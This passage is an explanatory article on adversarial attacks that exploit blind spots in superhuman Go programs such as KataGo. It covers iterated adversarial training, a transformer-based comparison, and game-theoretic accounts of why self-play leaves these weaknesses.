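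The big ring was much easier. Pelrine won on his third attempt, in July 2024, against the same network at 4,096 visits. At move 142 KataGo made an eye for its ring when there were still points to take elsewhere, which may mean it had partly detected the threat, but it still let him close the wall. Its last real chance came at move 232, when it could have forced a seki with one of his groups and gained time to capture another. To compare the methods, Pelrine used the December 2023 network for all three wins, so they aren't direct evidence about the May 2024 network.

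### What carried over and what didn't

A person who learns one defense can handle all the ring attacks. The group inside the ring has few liberties and no way to defend itself, so KataGo can save the ring by capturing that group first. The shape of the inner group and the size of the ring make little difference. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur would make the right defensive move virtually every time.

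KataGo's network seems to have learned something closer to a list of shapes. Training on the ring positions from 2022 and 2023 didn't protect it from the continuous-adversary's shape, and training on the positions added in February 2024 didn't protect it from a wider ring. The extra training didn't create the weakness to the wide ring, because the big-adversary also beats older 18-block networks. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network, compared with 27% for the adversary trained to beat that network.

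It is harder to tell whether the training increased the compute needed to attack KataGo. In 2023 Wang and colleagues noted that each percentage point of win rate took far more compute against a network that had trained on rings than against one that hadn't. They thought that much more of this training might eventually make an attack require too much compute to be practical. A year later the big-adversary got a better result than the continuous-adversary at 4,096 visits with a quarter of the compute, which suggests that attacks had not become harder. But the researchers had also improved their settings, and they attribute the continuous-adversary's slow progress to its long curriculum and the narrow shape it happened to settle on, not to the December 2023 network being inherently harder to beat. The three campaigns differ in too many ways to show a trend.

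The defended networks benefited more from search. The continuous-adversary won only 27% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, whereas Latest still lost 72% of its games with more than 150 times as much search. The May 2024 network improved much less, losing 56%, and a better adversary for the December network would have won more than 27%. Tseng and colleagues compared these results with games between each KataGo network and a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. Their strongest adversaries were harder to overcome with extra visits than the copy was, even though the copy plays far better Go.

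Wu wanted KataGo to handle rings better without getting worse at ordinary Go, since ordinary Go is what nearly all its users want it for. Hand-picked positions made up only a few tenths of a percent of its training, which is about the mildest form of the defence one could try. The results show that this small amount of adversarial training blocks the attacks it includes but not close variants. They are weaker evidence about a program trained mainly to be hard to exploit, which Tseng and colleagues tried to build, with 18% of its games played directly against an adversary.

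### Networks released since mid-2024

The May 2024 network was the strongest 18-block network at the time, but not KataGo's strongest overall. The project had begun releasing larger 28-block networks that month. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack them, because they would first have had to merge a newer version of KataGo into their own modified program. Their results therefore don't show whether the 28-block networks, or the transformers that joined the public run in 2026, still lose to a newly trained adversary.

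The three earlier networks give some reason to expect that they would. KataGo grew stronger and kept training on ring positions between December 2022 and May 2024, yet an adversary with new training beat it each time. If Wu added the big-adversary's positions to the run, as he had done with the previous two, that adversary's win rate probably collapsed as well, but this would be only weak evidence about the next adversary. The newer networks are larger, have trained on more ring positions and, in the case of the transformers, work differently inside. Any of these differences might help a network learn the general rule, although none of the 2023 and 2024 results shows a network starting to do so.

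Someone could test this with fairly little compute. Training the big-adversary took 293 GPU-days, which is about three weeks on eight Nvidia A6000 cards by the researchers' conversion rate. Attacking a larger victim network would take more compute, since every training game has to run it, and the attacker would need software that supports the new architecture.

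## Repeated rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added ring positions to a training run meant mainly for ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues also trained a network mainly to be hard to exploit. They let an adversary find an attack, trained the victim until it could withstand that attack, then trained the adversary again. They ran nine rounds of this process, which they call iterated adversarial training.

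### How a round works

In round $n$, the victim is $v_n$ and the adversary is $a_n$. The starting victim $v_0$ is Latest, and the starting adversary $a_0$ is the cyclic-adversary. Each round starts with the defence. The new victim $v_n$ begins with the weights of $v_{n-1}$ and plays 82% of its training games against itself and 18% against a frozen copy of $a_{n-1}$. The researchers then freeze $v_n$, and the new adversary $a_n$ begins with the weights of $a_{n-1}$ and trains against $v_n$ by victim-play.

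The self-play games are meant to preserve the victim's general strength. To choose the mixture, the researchers fine-tuned Latest on stored games, varying the share of self-play data from 25% to 99%. With 80% or less, the network often became much weaker against a copy of Latest. With 95% or more, it took longer to learn to beat the cyclic-adversary, so they settled on 90%. The victim learns from both sides of a self-play game but only from its own moves against the adversary, so self-play makes up 82% of the games but about 90% of the data.

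The researchers stopped training the victim when its win rate against the adversary levelled off. They had no fixed rule for the adversary, but usually stopped training it once it won most games against a victim with a chosen number of visits, or once it had used up a rough training budget.

Wu's positional method needs people to recognise dangerous ring positions and save them. Iterated training needs no knowledge of Go because the adversary produces the positions, but it takes more games to train the same defence. It also devotes a far larger share of training to these positions, since only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's own games start from ring positions. The researchers accepted some loss of strength in return. With 4,096 visits each, Latest won 66% of its games against $v_9$. They estimate that $v_9$ is 107 Elo points weaker, which still leaves it far above any human.

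| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most victim visits in the adversary's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

### Every adversary against every victim

The researchers also played all the adversaries against all the victims at several visit counts. Whichever program trained last tends to win. With at least 16 visits, a victim usually beats the adversary it trained against and every earlier one. An adversary usually beats the earlier victims and, at least at low visit counts, the victim it trained against.

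The victims can probably still defend against old attacks because their training data still contained them. KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent games, and these victims' window was large enough to hold the games from every previous defence round, which the researchers hadn't planned. Each adversary's window was smaller, and the data from one round had left it by the end of the next. The adversaries beat the earlier victims anyway, which suggests that an attack on a newer network also works on the older ones.

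At 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained against, but it rarely reached 100%. A superhuman program shouldn't lose any games to an opponent that plays Go this badly. At 16 visits the victims still lost a significant share of their games, and at 4 visits they remained easy to beat. The researchers trained $v_1$ for 61 GPU-days in the hope of a 100% win rate, although its win rate had levelled off after 14.

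Longer training helped a little at low visit counts. During the final defence round, $v_9$'s win rate against $a_8$ at 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%, while its win rate at 300 visits stayed around 97%. The victims trained with 300 visits per move, so search probably compensated for many of the network's remaining errors. A victim that wins nearly all its training games has few losses to learn from.

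The later rounds also tested the victims less severely. Progress slowed so much in round 5 that the researchers no longer expected to reach high visit counts, and $a_5$, $a_6$ and $a_8$ did badly against victims with 16 or more visits. The last four defences therefore faced adversaries whose latest training had stopped at 64 visits or fewer. Tseng's team is unsure whether training against such weak opponents is useful.

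The victims had apparently not become harder to attack by round 5, because $a_9$ beat every one of them, including $v_5$, $v_6$ and $v_8$, even at 4,096 visits. The researchers think the weaker adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. $a_9$ also had better settings, because early in its run the researchers made the victim's training settings match the ones used in tests.

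### Three attacks on the final victim

No victim trained against $a_9$. The researchers tested $v_9$ against $a_9$ and two adversaries that had not trained against the intermediate victims. Like these two, an outside attacker would have access to the finished network but not to the intermediate ones.

| Adversary | Starting point | New training, GPU-days | All training, as a share of $v_9$'s | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
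|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_9$ | $a_8$ | 1,005 | 26% | probably about 90% | 59% | 42% |
| atari-adversary | early checkpoint of the cyclic-adversary | 1,237 | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| stall-adversary | finished cyclic-adversary | 211 | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The published version of the paper by Tseng and colleagues reports that $a_9$ wins 90% of its games against $v_9$, but doesn't give the number of visits. The number must be below 4,096, because $a_9$ wins only 59% at that setting. It is most likely 512, which is the highest number $a_9$ trained against and the one used for the atari-adversary's 81% win rate, quoted next to the 90%.

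The 26% compares 7,337 GPU-days for $a_9$ with 28,296 for $v_9$, but the two totals overlap. The total for $v_9$ covers training Latest, the nine defences, the cyclic-adversary and the adversaries $a_1$ to $a_8$. The total for $a_9$ includes the cyclic-adversary and the same eight adversaries, which account for most of it. Someone who already had $a_8$ would need only the last 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the defender's total. An attacker with only a copy of $v_9$ could not train $a_9$ the same way, because it learned its attack by training against victims that an outsider wouldn't have.

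The atari-adversary started from the checkpoint that also produced the gift-adversary, which attacked large groups of any shape. After about 500 GPU-days of training, it won more than 60% of its games against $v_9$ at 256 visits. The cyclic-adversary had needed longer to reach that win rate against Latest. The atari-adversary's progress then stalled, and it won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits.

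The researchers expected the stall-adversary to be a stronger attack because it started from the finished cyclic-adversary, which could already beat Latest even when Latest used a lot of search. When $v_9$ used 512 visits, the stall-adversary beat it more often than the atari-adversary did, and won as often with 64 visits of its own as with 600. But when $v_9$ used 4,096 visits, the stall-adversary did hardly any better than the atari-adversary.

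The adversary is named for passing on its first few moves. In one game it didn't place a stone until move 9. It is unclear what the passes achieve. When the adversary plays Black, White could win at once on komi by passing in reply, but a default KataGo setting forbids that. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues think that training with the setting off would probably have led to some other ring attack.

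### What changes from ring to ring

Every adversary in the nine rounds captured rings, but the rings varied. In round 1 the group inside was small and alive, and the adversary coaxed the victim into making a ring with an eye. In round 2 the inner group was very large. In rounds 4 to 6 it was small again, but the adversary now claimed its own territory first, with the future inner group at the edge, and then let the victim come in and cut that group off. In rounds 7 and 8 the inner group contained kos.

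The last adversary, $a_9$, also began with kos, then switched to a diamond of four stones, which the victim surrounds with a square. This invented board shows the shape, with the victim as Black.

```
    A B C D E F G
7   . . . . . . .
6   . X X X X X .
5   . X . O . X .
4   . X O . O X .
3   . X . O . X .
2   . X X X X X .
1   . . . . . . .
```

White's four stones have one eye, at D4, and no room for another. Black can capture them by filling C5, E5, C3 and E3 and then playing D4. That takes at most five moves, and the ring has plenty of outside liberties here, so Black has time. White's plan works only if Black doesn't capture the stones. In one game against $v_9$ with 65,536 visits, $a_9$ completed its diamond at move 39, and the ring around it had closed by move 80. The adversary finished the outer wall at move 193, when the ring was already lost, and captured the ring at move 231.

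The atari-adversary builds a long ring that includes bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them.

```
    A B C D E
4   . . . . .
3   . X . X .
2   . X . X .
1   . . . . .
```

If White plays C3, Black connects at C2, and if White plays C2, Black connects at C3. This joint is common in normal play because the opponent can't cut it. But connecting fills one of the group's liberties. Suppose Black's ring has three liberties left, two in a joint and one somewhere else. White plays in the joint, Black connects, and White takes the last liberty and captures the ring. The adversary also leaves many of its own stones in atari, and the victim could save itself by capturing one of them. In one game the first joint appeared at move 24. The adversary began threatening the joints at move 217, and $v_9$ kept connecting and lost the whole group at move 223.

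The stall-adversary's ring is closer to the original, typically a square about six points wide. At 512 victim visits, $a_9$ wins on boards as small as 11×11, while the atari-adversary needs a board of at least 15×15.

These differences hardly matter to a human player. Capturing the weak group inside still saves most of the rings, and a player facing the bamboo joints only has to notice that connecting leaves the group with one liberty.

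### Did the victim become harder to exploit?

Attacking $v_9$ took more compute than attacking the defended Latest when the victim used many visits. With the victim at 4,096 visits, the cyclic-adversary won 94% of its games against the defended Latest after 1,206 GPU-days of training, while the atari-adversary won 4% against $v_9$ after 1,401 GPU-days. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the work, also reports that finding the new attacks took more compute than attacking an undefended KataGo. At 256 visits, though, the atari-adversary succeeded with less compute than the cyclic-adversary had.

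Some evidence also suggests that the victims learned more than the particular rings they trained on. The continuous-adversary, which beat KataGo's December 2023 network, won only 5% of its games against $v_9$, although none of the victims had trained against it. The victims got steadily better at resisting it up to $v_4$, then stopped improving. In the other direction, $a_9$ transferred much better, winning 66% of its games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096 without having trained against it. This suggests that nine rounds of direct play covered more kinds of ring than KataGo's stored positions had by then.

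The main evidence against a real gain is that $a_9$ still won 42% of its games when $v_9$ used 65,536 visits. By the usual Elo formula, raising $v_9$'s search from 4,096 to 65,536 visits gained it about 120 points against $a_9$, or roughly 100 per tenfold increase. Latest gained about 135 per tenfold increase against the cyclic-adversary. This rough comparison gives no sign that the training made search better at correcting the error.

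The failures of the other two adversaries also don't show that an outsider would need as much compute as $a_9$ did. The cyclic-adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly began beating Latest at high visit counts. The atari-adversary might have done the same with more training, or it might have stayed at 4%. Tseng and colleagues say they can't predict which.

The researchers conclude that the balance favours the attacker, although the defence used much less compute in each round. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries used 18 times as much compute as the victims. Mistakes in the experiment had little effect on this ratio. An unnecessary curriculum stage probably wasted about 420 GPU-days of the fourth attack, and 47 GPU-days of the first defence brought no improvement at 300 visits. Excluding both amounts, the ratio would be about 20.

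Patching a known attack therefore takes little compute, but a frozen network also has to withstand attacks that nobody has found yet. Its developers must find each one before they can train against it, while an attacker needs only one that they missed. Finding an attack in this experiment took about 570 GPU-days on average, so finding fifty more would take as much compute as everything that went into $v_9$, and nobody knows whether fifty would be enough. The better resistance to the continuous-adversary suggests that new ring attacks might eventually run out, but $a_9$ also beat all the earlier victims, so its attack had worked throughout the nine rounds of training.

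### Proposals for a better defence

Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways to improve adversarial training but tested neither. One is to reduce the compute needed to produce each attack, so that the victim can train against many more of them. The other is to make the victim learn a general rule from a few examples.

Latent adversarial training might help a network generalise from few attacks, as the 2024 version of the paper proposes, or help find attacks faster, as the published version proposes. It changes the network's internal activations until the output goes wrong, then trains the network to give the right output anyway. Because it doesn't have to find a board position that fools the network, it could take much less computation than training an adversary over hundreds of thousands of games. A related method, relaxed adversarial training, lets the adversary describe a kind of input that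 would cause a failure without having to construct one.

Both would be awkward to apply to Go. A network whose activations have been changed may no longer represent any real board, so the right evaluation is unclear. Training would have to use only changes that leave the winner the same, and in Go a single stone can decide who wins. Such changes could come from the pairs of positions that Wang's team made, in which closing a ring alters the network's activations but not the outcome.

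The researchers also mention training against a varied population of opponents, and defences that keep updating the victim while an attacker is learning to exploit it. Updating the victim would change how much compute each side needs, because the defender would no longer have to find each attack in advance. The fourth defence round took 8 GPU-days, or about 14 hours on eight A6000 cards by the paper's conversion rate. An attack that took hundreds of GPU-days to find might then work for less than a day.

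This would work better for a program running on a company's servers than for KataGo. Anyone can download a KataGo network and train against that fixed copy for as long as they like, and copies already in use wouldn't update themselves. Frequent updates could also damage the network. When the researchers fine-tuned Latest at KataGo's normal learning rate, its strength dropped sharply at first, and they had to cut the rate to a tenth.

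## Convolutional architecture or self-play training: which is to blame?

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were built by separate teams, but all three misjudge large rings. All three use a convolutional network and AlphaZero-style self-play, so comparing them can't show which one causes the error. David Wu's double-counting hypothesis attributes the error to convolution combined with a shortage of rings in the training data. Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by training a Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network.

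### How a transformer reads the board

In a convolutional network, news of a distant stone has to travel through many layers. A transformer has no such restriction. It cuts the board into patches, and in every layer each patch can take in information from any other patch, however far away. For patch $i$, the layer computes

$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

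The vector $v_j$ holds the information that patch $j$ contributes. The network also computes vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ of length $d$ from the contents of the patches, and the better $q_i$ and $k_j$ match, the larger the weight $a_{ij}$. The distance between patches affects the weight only if the network learns to use it.

A transformer's attention could help with rings. If the network stores, for each stone, the location of another stone in the same group, the next layer can look up what was stored for that other stone, which doubles its reach. On a ring of sixteen stones, no stone is more than eight steps from any other, so three doublings would connect them all. The network could then list the group's liberties by location instead of adding up counts, so it would count a liberty reached from both directions only once. Training might not find this method, though. A transformer can also learn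 to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour, as Wu suspects convolutional networks do.

### A transformer trained from scratch

Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs, output heads and training method, and put a transformer in place of the layers in between. Each patch covers a two-by-two block of points, so a full-size board, padded to 20 by 20, becomes 100 patches. The final network has 16 layers and 29 million parameters, compared with 47 million for Latest. It learned only from games that transformers had played against themselves, so it can't have copied its errors from a convolutional program. The researchers also left out the stored positions, some with rings, from which KataGo starts some of its own games.

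They estimate that an efficient training run would take 563 V100 GPU-days. The actual run took 1,247 because the network ran at a needlessly high numerical precision. Even the larger figure is less than 6% of the compute they estimate for Latest.

The transformer still became very strong. With 32,768 visits, its estimated rating is 3,863, just below 3,877, the highest rating any human had reached by May 2024. A version with 65,536 visits and 64 search threads peaked at ninth place on the KGS server. In games against two paid professionals, it beat Yilun Yang, a 7 dan, and won one of two games against Ryan Li, a 4 dan.

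Li won the first game by playing the Flying Dagger, a corner sequence that KataGo learned to handle only after Wu added it to the training data. He agreed to avoid it in the second game and lost. A different kind of network therefore shared one of early KataGo's blind spots, apparently because ordinary self-play had included too few examples of the sequence in both cases.

The cyclic-adversary had never trained against a transformer, but it won 2.5% of its games against one using 512 visits. It had beaten ELF OpenGo about as often, and it is too weak a player to have won by playing well. The researchers then trained it further against the transformer, raising the transformer's search from 1 visit to 2,048. This took an estimated 409 GPU-days (711 in practice, for the same reason as before). The retrained adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the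 maximum used in training.

Its rings sit nearer the centre of the board than the original ones, with small groups inside them and little open space. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, using the same settings as the KGS version. This was the easiest of his attacks on the networks in that study. He gave the groups surrounding the ring plenty of liberties, so the transformer could save itself only by reacting early.

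The transformer's error persists on small boards, which suggests that the cause is not simply that 16 layers may be too few to follow a ring around a full-size board. The retrained adversary still won on boards as small as 13×13, about the same limit as for the original attack on Latest. The researchers also built an 11×11 position by hand in which Black was winning and the stones formed a ring. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, so the error depends on the ring being closed, as it does in KataGo. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the unbroken ring correctly too, giving White 6.5%, so four times as much search was enough to correct the error in this position.

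The researchers also trained a small convolutional network as a control, using nearly the same self-play settings. The retrained adversary also beat this network very often, so its new attack does not depend on a weakness specific to transformers. In both networks, the vulnerability appeared early in training and grew as the network got stronger.

That last pattern looks odd, but the researchers describe a habit of human beginners that may explain it. Some beginners rush to capture stones that the opponent can't save. This wastes moves, but it also removes stones that an attacker might use later. Players who improve stop doing it and lose the accidental protection.

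### What the experiment leaves open

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment shows that a Go program can have the weakness without convolution, but it does not rule out that convolution makes a difference. The convolutional control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which the researchers take as a hint that transformers are marginally more robust. The experiment also compared the networks' play, not their internal computations, so the two could be making the same mistake for different reasons.

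The study also tested only one, modest transformer. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would judge rings correctly. Their network had room to improve, since another 16-layer transformer that learned from KataGo's stronger games was an estimated 277 Elo points stronger at 300 visits. More training of the same kind would probably not have removed the weakness, because Latest had far more of it and misjudged rings just as badly.

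Ju and colleagues replaced some of the blocks in a convolutional network with transformer blocks, which use attention. On 9×9 boards they compared eleven arrangements of six blocks, playing each against four KataGo networks. The all-convolutional network won 54.6% of its games and the all-transformer network won 39.9%. The best arrangement, with transformers as the third and sixth blocks, won 60.8%. A network that began with a transformer block did badly, which suggests that it helps to work out local shapes before relating distant ones. On the full-size board, their ten-block hybrid, ResTNet, had three transformer blocks and won 60.9% of its games, against 53.6% for a purely convolutional network.

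In their test against the cyclic-adversary, each game started from one of 24 recorded openings in which a ring was already forming. The adversary played each opening 30 times against each network. The table compares the results with those for Latest and the 16-layer transformer.

| Network | Learned from | Adversary | Test | Adversary's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest (convolutional) | self-play | original | 4,096 victim visits | 97.3% |
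| 16-layer transformer | self-play | original | 512 victim visits | 2.5% |
| 16-layer transformer | self-play | retrained | 65,536 victim visits | 78% |
| 10-block convolutional | human games | original | starts with ring forming | 70.4% |
| 10-block hybrid | human games | original | starts with ring forming | 23.9% |

The hybrid's result is encouraging, but it comes from a frozen adversary. The transformer looked far safer than the hybrid against a frozen adversary, then lost most of its games once the researchers retrained the attacker against it. The same thing happened to KataGo's first ring-trained networks. Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary, so their test doesn't measure how much harder the hybrid is to attack. It can still show that attention helps a network judge a ring already on the board, at least when both networks learn from the same games.

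The rows for human games show that self-play is not necessary for the weakness. The ten-block convolutional network never played itself during training, yet the attack worked on it 70% of the time. Convolution is not necessary either. In all five rows, the training data contains very few large rings.

KataGo's own transformers, which joined its public run in August 2026, can't show which is to blame either. That run has included ring positions since December 2022, so a transformer from it that resisted the attack might do so because of those positions rather than its architecture. A cleaner test would be to train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same kind of games, without added rings, and then train a fresh adversary against each. Tseng and colleagues came close with their control, but they trained an adversary only against the transformer.

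### Why self-play should remove weaknesses

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, although elsewhere in the paper they allow that the problem may be deep learning more generally. They suggest that a program whose only opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way may explore too little and get stuck.

Suppose two players meet $T$ times, using strategies $x_t$ and $y_t$ in game $t$. Player 1's regret is how much more it would have won per game with the best single strategy in hindsight:

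$$r_1=\max_x\frac1T\sum_t u(x,y_t)-\frac1T\sum_t u(x_t,y_t)$$

Here $u$ is player 1's average result, as before. Player 2's regret $r_2$ is the same thing from the other side. When the two are added, the results of the actual games cancel:

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)=r_1+r_2$$

The strategies $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are mixtures that pick one of that player's past strategies at random before each game. The left-hand side is at least as large as the exploitability of $\bar y$, because $\min_y u(\bar x,y)$ can't exceed the value of the game. If both players' regrets shrink to zero as they learn, no opponent can exploit the mixture. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved a related result for fictitious play, where each player always chooses the best reply to the mixture of the opponent's past strategies.

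KataGo's training falls short of this in two relevant ways. The guarantee covers the mixture of all past versions, but people download a single network. More importantly, regret compares a player with the best possible strategy, including strategies that neither player has tried. KataGo improves by searching a few hundred or a few thousand moves around what its current network considers plausible. If a winning plan needs dozens of moves that look worthless, the search won't find it, and the player's true regret stays high even though its results don't show it.

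Because Go has perfect information, a program could in principle reach the same ideal more simply. With a separate memory entry for every position, it could learn the value of finished games, then of positions one move earlier, and so on back to the empty board. This requires visiting every position repeatedly, but a full-size board has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, and Latest's 57 million training games contain roughly $10^{10}$. The network has to estimate the values of the rest from similar positions.

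To be unexploitable, a program needs to be right only about the positions that can arise when it plays its own moves and the opponent plays anything. Self-play mostly covers positions that arise when both sides play sensibly, and the adversary wins in positions it leaves out.

### Two copies with one blind spot

If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe during self-play, the player who owns the ring does not defend it. The opponent is a copy of the same network, so it makes the same mistake and does not attack. The ring survives, and the result of the game goes into the training data as evidence that the ring was safe.

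A rough calculation shows how stable this is. If capturing the ring takes three particular moves, the policy head gives each a probability of 2%, and the owner never defends, then without search the attacker would capture the ring in one game out of 125,000. The value head would learn that the owner keeps the ring more than 99.99% of the time. That prediction is accurate for games between two copies of KataGo but fails against an opponent that knows how to attack.

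Real training includes search, so the mistakes that remain are those where search fails to find the capture. When training does produce a capture, the policy head learns to try it more often, and the error should start to shrink. But this takes many such games, and large rings that aren't already safe are very rare in natural games.

Random exploration doesn't do much to make self-play try moves that the network underrates. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a convolutional Go program trained by self-play without search. Its network estimates a value $Q$ for every move, and the program plays each move with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is 0.081 and a win is worth at least 5. If the network underrates a move by 0.5, that move becomes nearly 500 times less likely than one it rates correctly. A safeguard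 gives every move a probability of at least 0.00003, but the chance of playing four particular moves in a row at that probability is about $10^{-18}$.

Liu and Wang write that QZero learns a Nash equilibrium policy, but their results show that it had not reached one. They planned to lower $\alpha$ step by step as training approached an equilibrium, and never did because training was still far from convergence. Without search, QZero settled at 5 dan on an online platform, roughly 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. Liu and Wang report no games against an opponent trained to exploit it, so we can't tell from QZero whether self-play without search leaves the same gaps.

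Self-play therefore explains well why KataGo's training did not penalise the error. It explains less well why the network was so confident about shapes it had hardly seen, or why it still misjudged some rings after training on others. Those look like failures of generalisation, which a network trained on human games can also have.

### Going round in circles

Game theorists had another reason to distrust self-play. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a program that always trains to beat its latest version can go round the loop forever without improving. In 2019 David Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to split any symmetric zero-sum game into a part that behaves like a rating and a part that consists of such loops. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the average result of player $v$ against player $w$, and let $f(v)$ be the average of $\phi(v,w)$ over all players in a population. Then

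$$\phi(v,w)=\underbrace{f(v)-f(w)}_{\text{rating}}+\underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{loops}}$$

where $c(v,w)$ is whatever the ratings fail to explain.

The Go results give an example with three players: Latest with 4,096 visits, the cyclic-adversary, and an amateur who always beats the adversary and always loses to Latest. Latest scores −0.946 against the adversary and 1 against the amateur. Each player's rating is its average score against all three players, counting 0 against itself, which gives Latest 0.018, the amateur 0 and the adversary −0.018. The ratings are almost equal, and the loop term is 0.982 in each of the three pairings, so this population is practically rock-paper-scissors.

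The ratings depend on which players are included. With 98 such amateurs in the population instead of one, Latest's rating rises to 0.97 and the adversary's falls to −0.97. The ratings average over opponents, most of whom now play ordinary Go, so Latest's one loss, to the adversary, has little effect.

Czarnecki and colleagues picture a real game as a spinning top, with skill increasing toward the narrow tip, where loops become rare. In their formal version, players fall into layers, and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. Latest (a superhuman program), the adversary (a 17-kyu program) and the amateur (an ordinary club player) must all share a layer, because any other arrangement would contradict one of the three results. Either the narrow tip begins above Latest, or the spinning top describes the players that training usually produces better than it describes every possible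 strategy.

KataGo's training did not go round in circles, though. The loop exists, but self-play never entered it, because no version of KataGo played the way the adversary does. Keeping past opponents in training would not have been enough to fix this, because something first had to produce an opponent that played that way.

### Training against a population

Several methods try to do that by training many players together. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps a population of players and records how each does against the others. It treats the choice of player as a small game, computes an equilibrium mixture of the players, and trains a new player to beat that mixture. The new player joins the population, and the process repeats. If no possible player can beat the mixture, it is an equilibrium of the full game.

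For the three players above, the equilibrium mixture is 34% Latest, 34% adversary and 32% amateur. A new network would therefore spend about a third of its games against the adversary, compared with 18% in Tseng and colleagues' iterated training, where people chose the share. If the step that trains the new player misses the ring attack, as KataGo's self-play did, the equilibrium will not account for it either.

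League training, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar in 2019, trains the main players against themselves, their past versions and a group of exploiters, which are players trained to find weaknesses. Some exploiters train only to beat the current main players, as the adversary does in victim-play. If one of them found the ring attack, the main players would start to face rings regularly in training.

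The closest evidence that training against a population of opponents helps comes from much simpler games. In 2022, Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave trained victims this way in two small simulated environments. The victims remained exploitable, but new adversaries needed more training to beat them, and larger populations gave more protection.

DeepNash, which Julien Perolat and colleagues applied to the board game Stratego in 2022, is designed to stop players from circling through strategies. It changes the rewards by adding a penalty for straying from a reference strategy, which makes learning settle down. The result becomes the new reference, and repeating this moves the players towards an equilibrium of the original game. Stratego has a game tree about $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so scale is no obstacle. But KataGo's problem was that neither player ever visited the dangerous positions,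 and DeepNash's method doesn't address that, so something else would have to lead it to build rings.

Tseng and colleagues name PSRO and DeepNash as possible remedies and describe methods that keep a population of strategies as promising, though they tested none of them on Go. Their iterated training is the closest to a population method, but it followed a single line of adversaries, all descended from the cyclic-adversary. Training does little to push an adversary that already wins with rings toward other attacks.

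Compute is the main obstacle. If each exploiter used as much compute as the average attack in the nine rounds, a league with twenty exploiters would use about 11,400 GPU-days, roughly half of what went into Latest. Exploiters trained with less compute might be enough, but the adversaries that trained against victims using little search often failed once the victim searched more.
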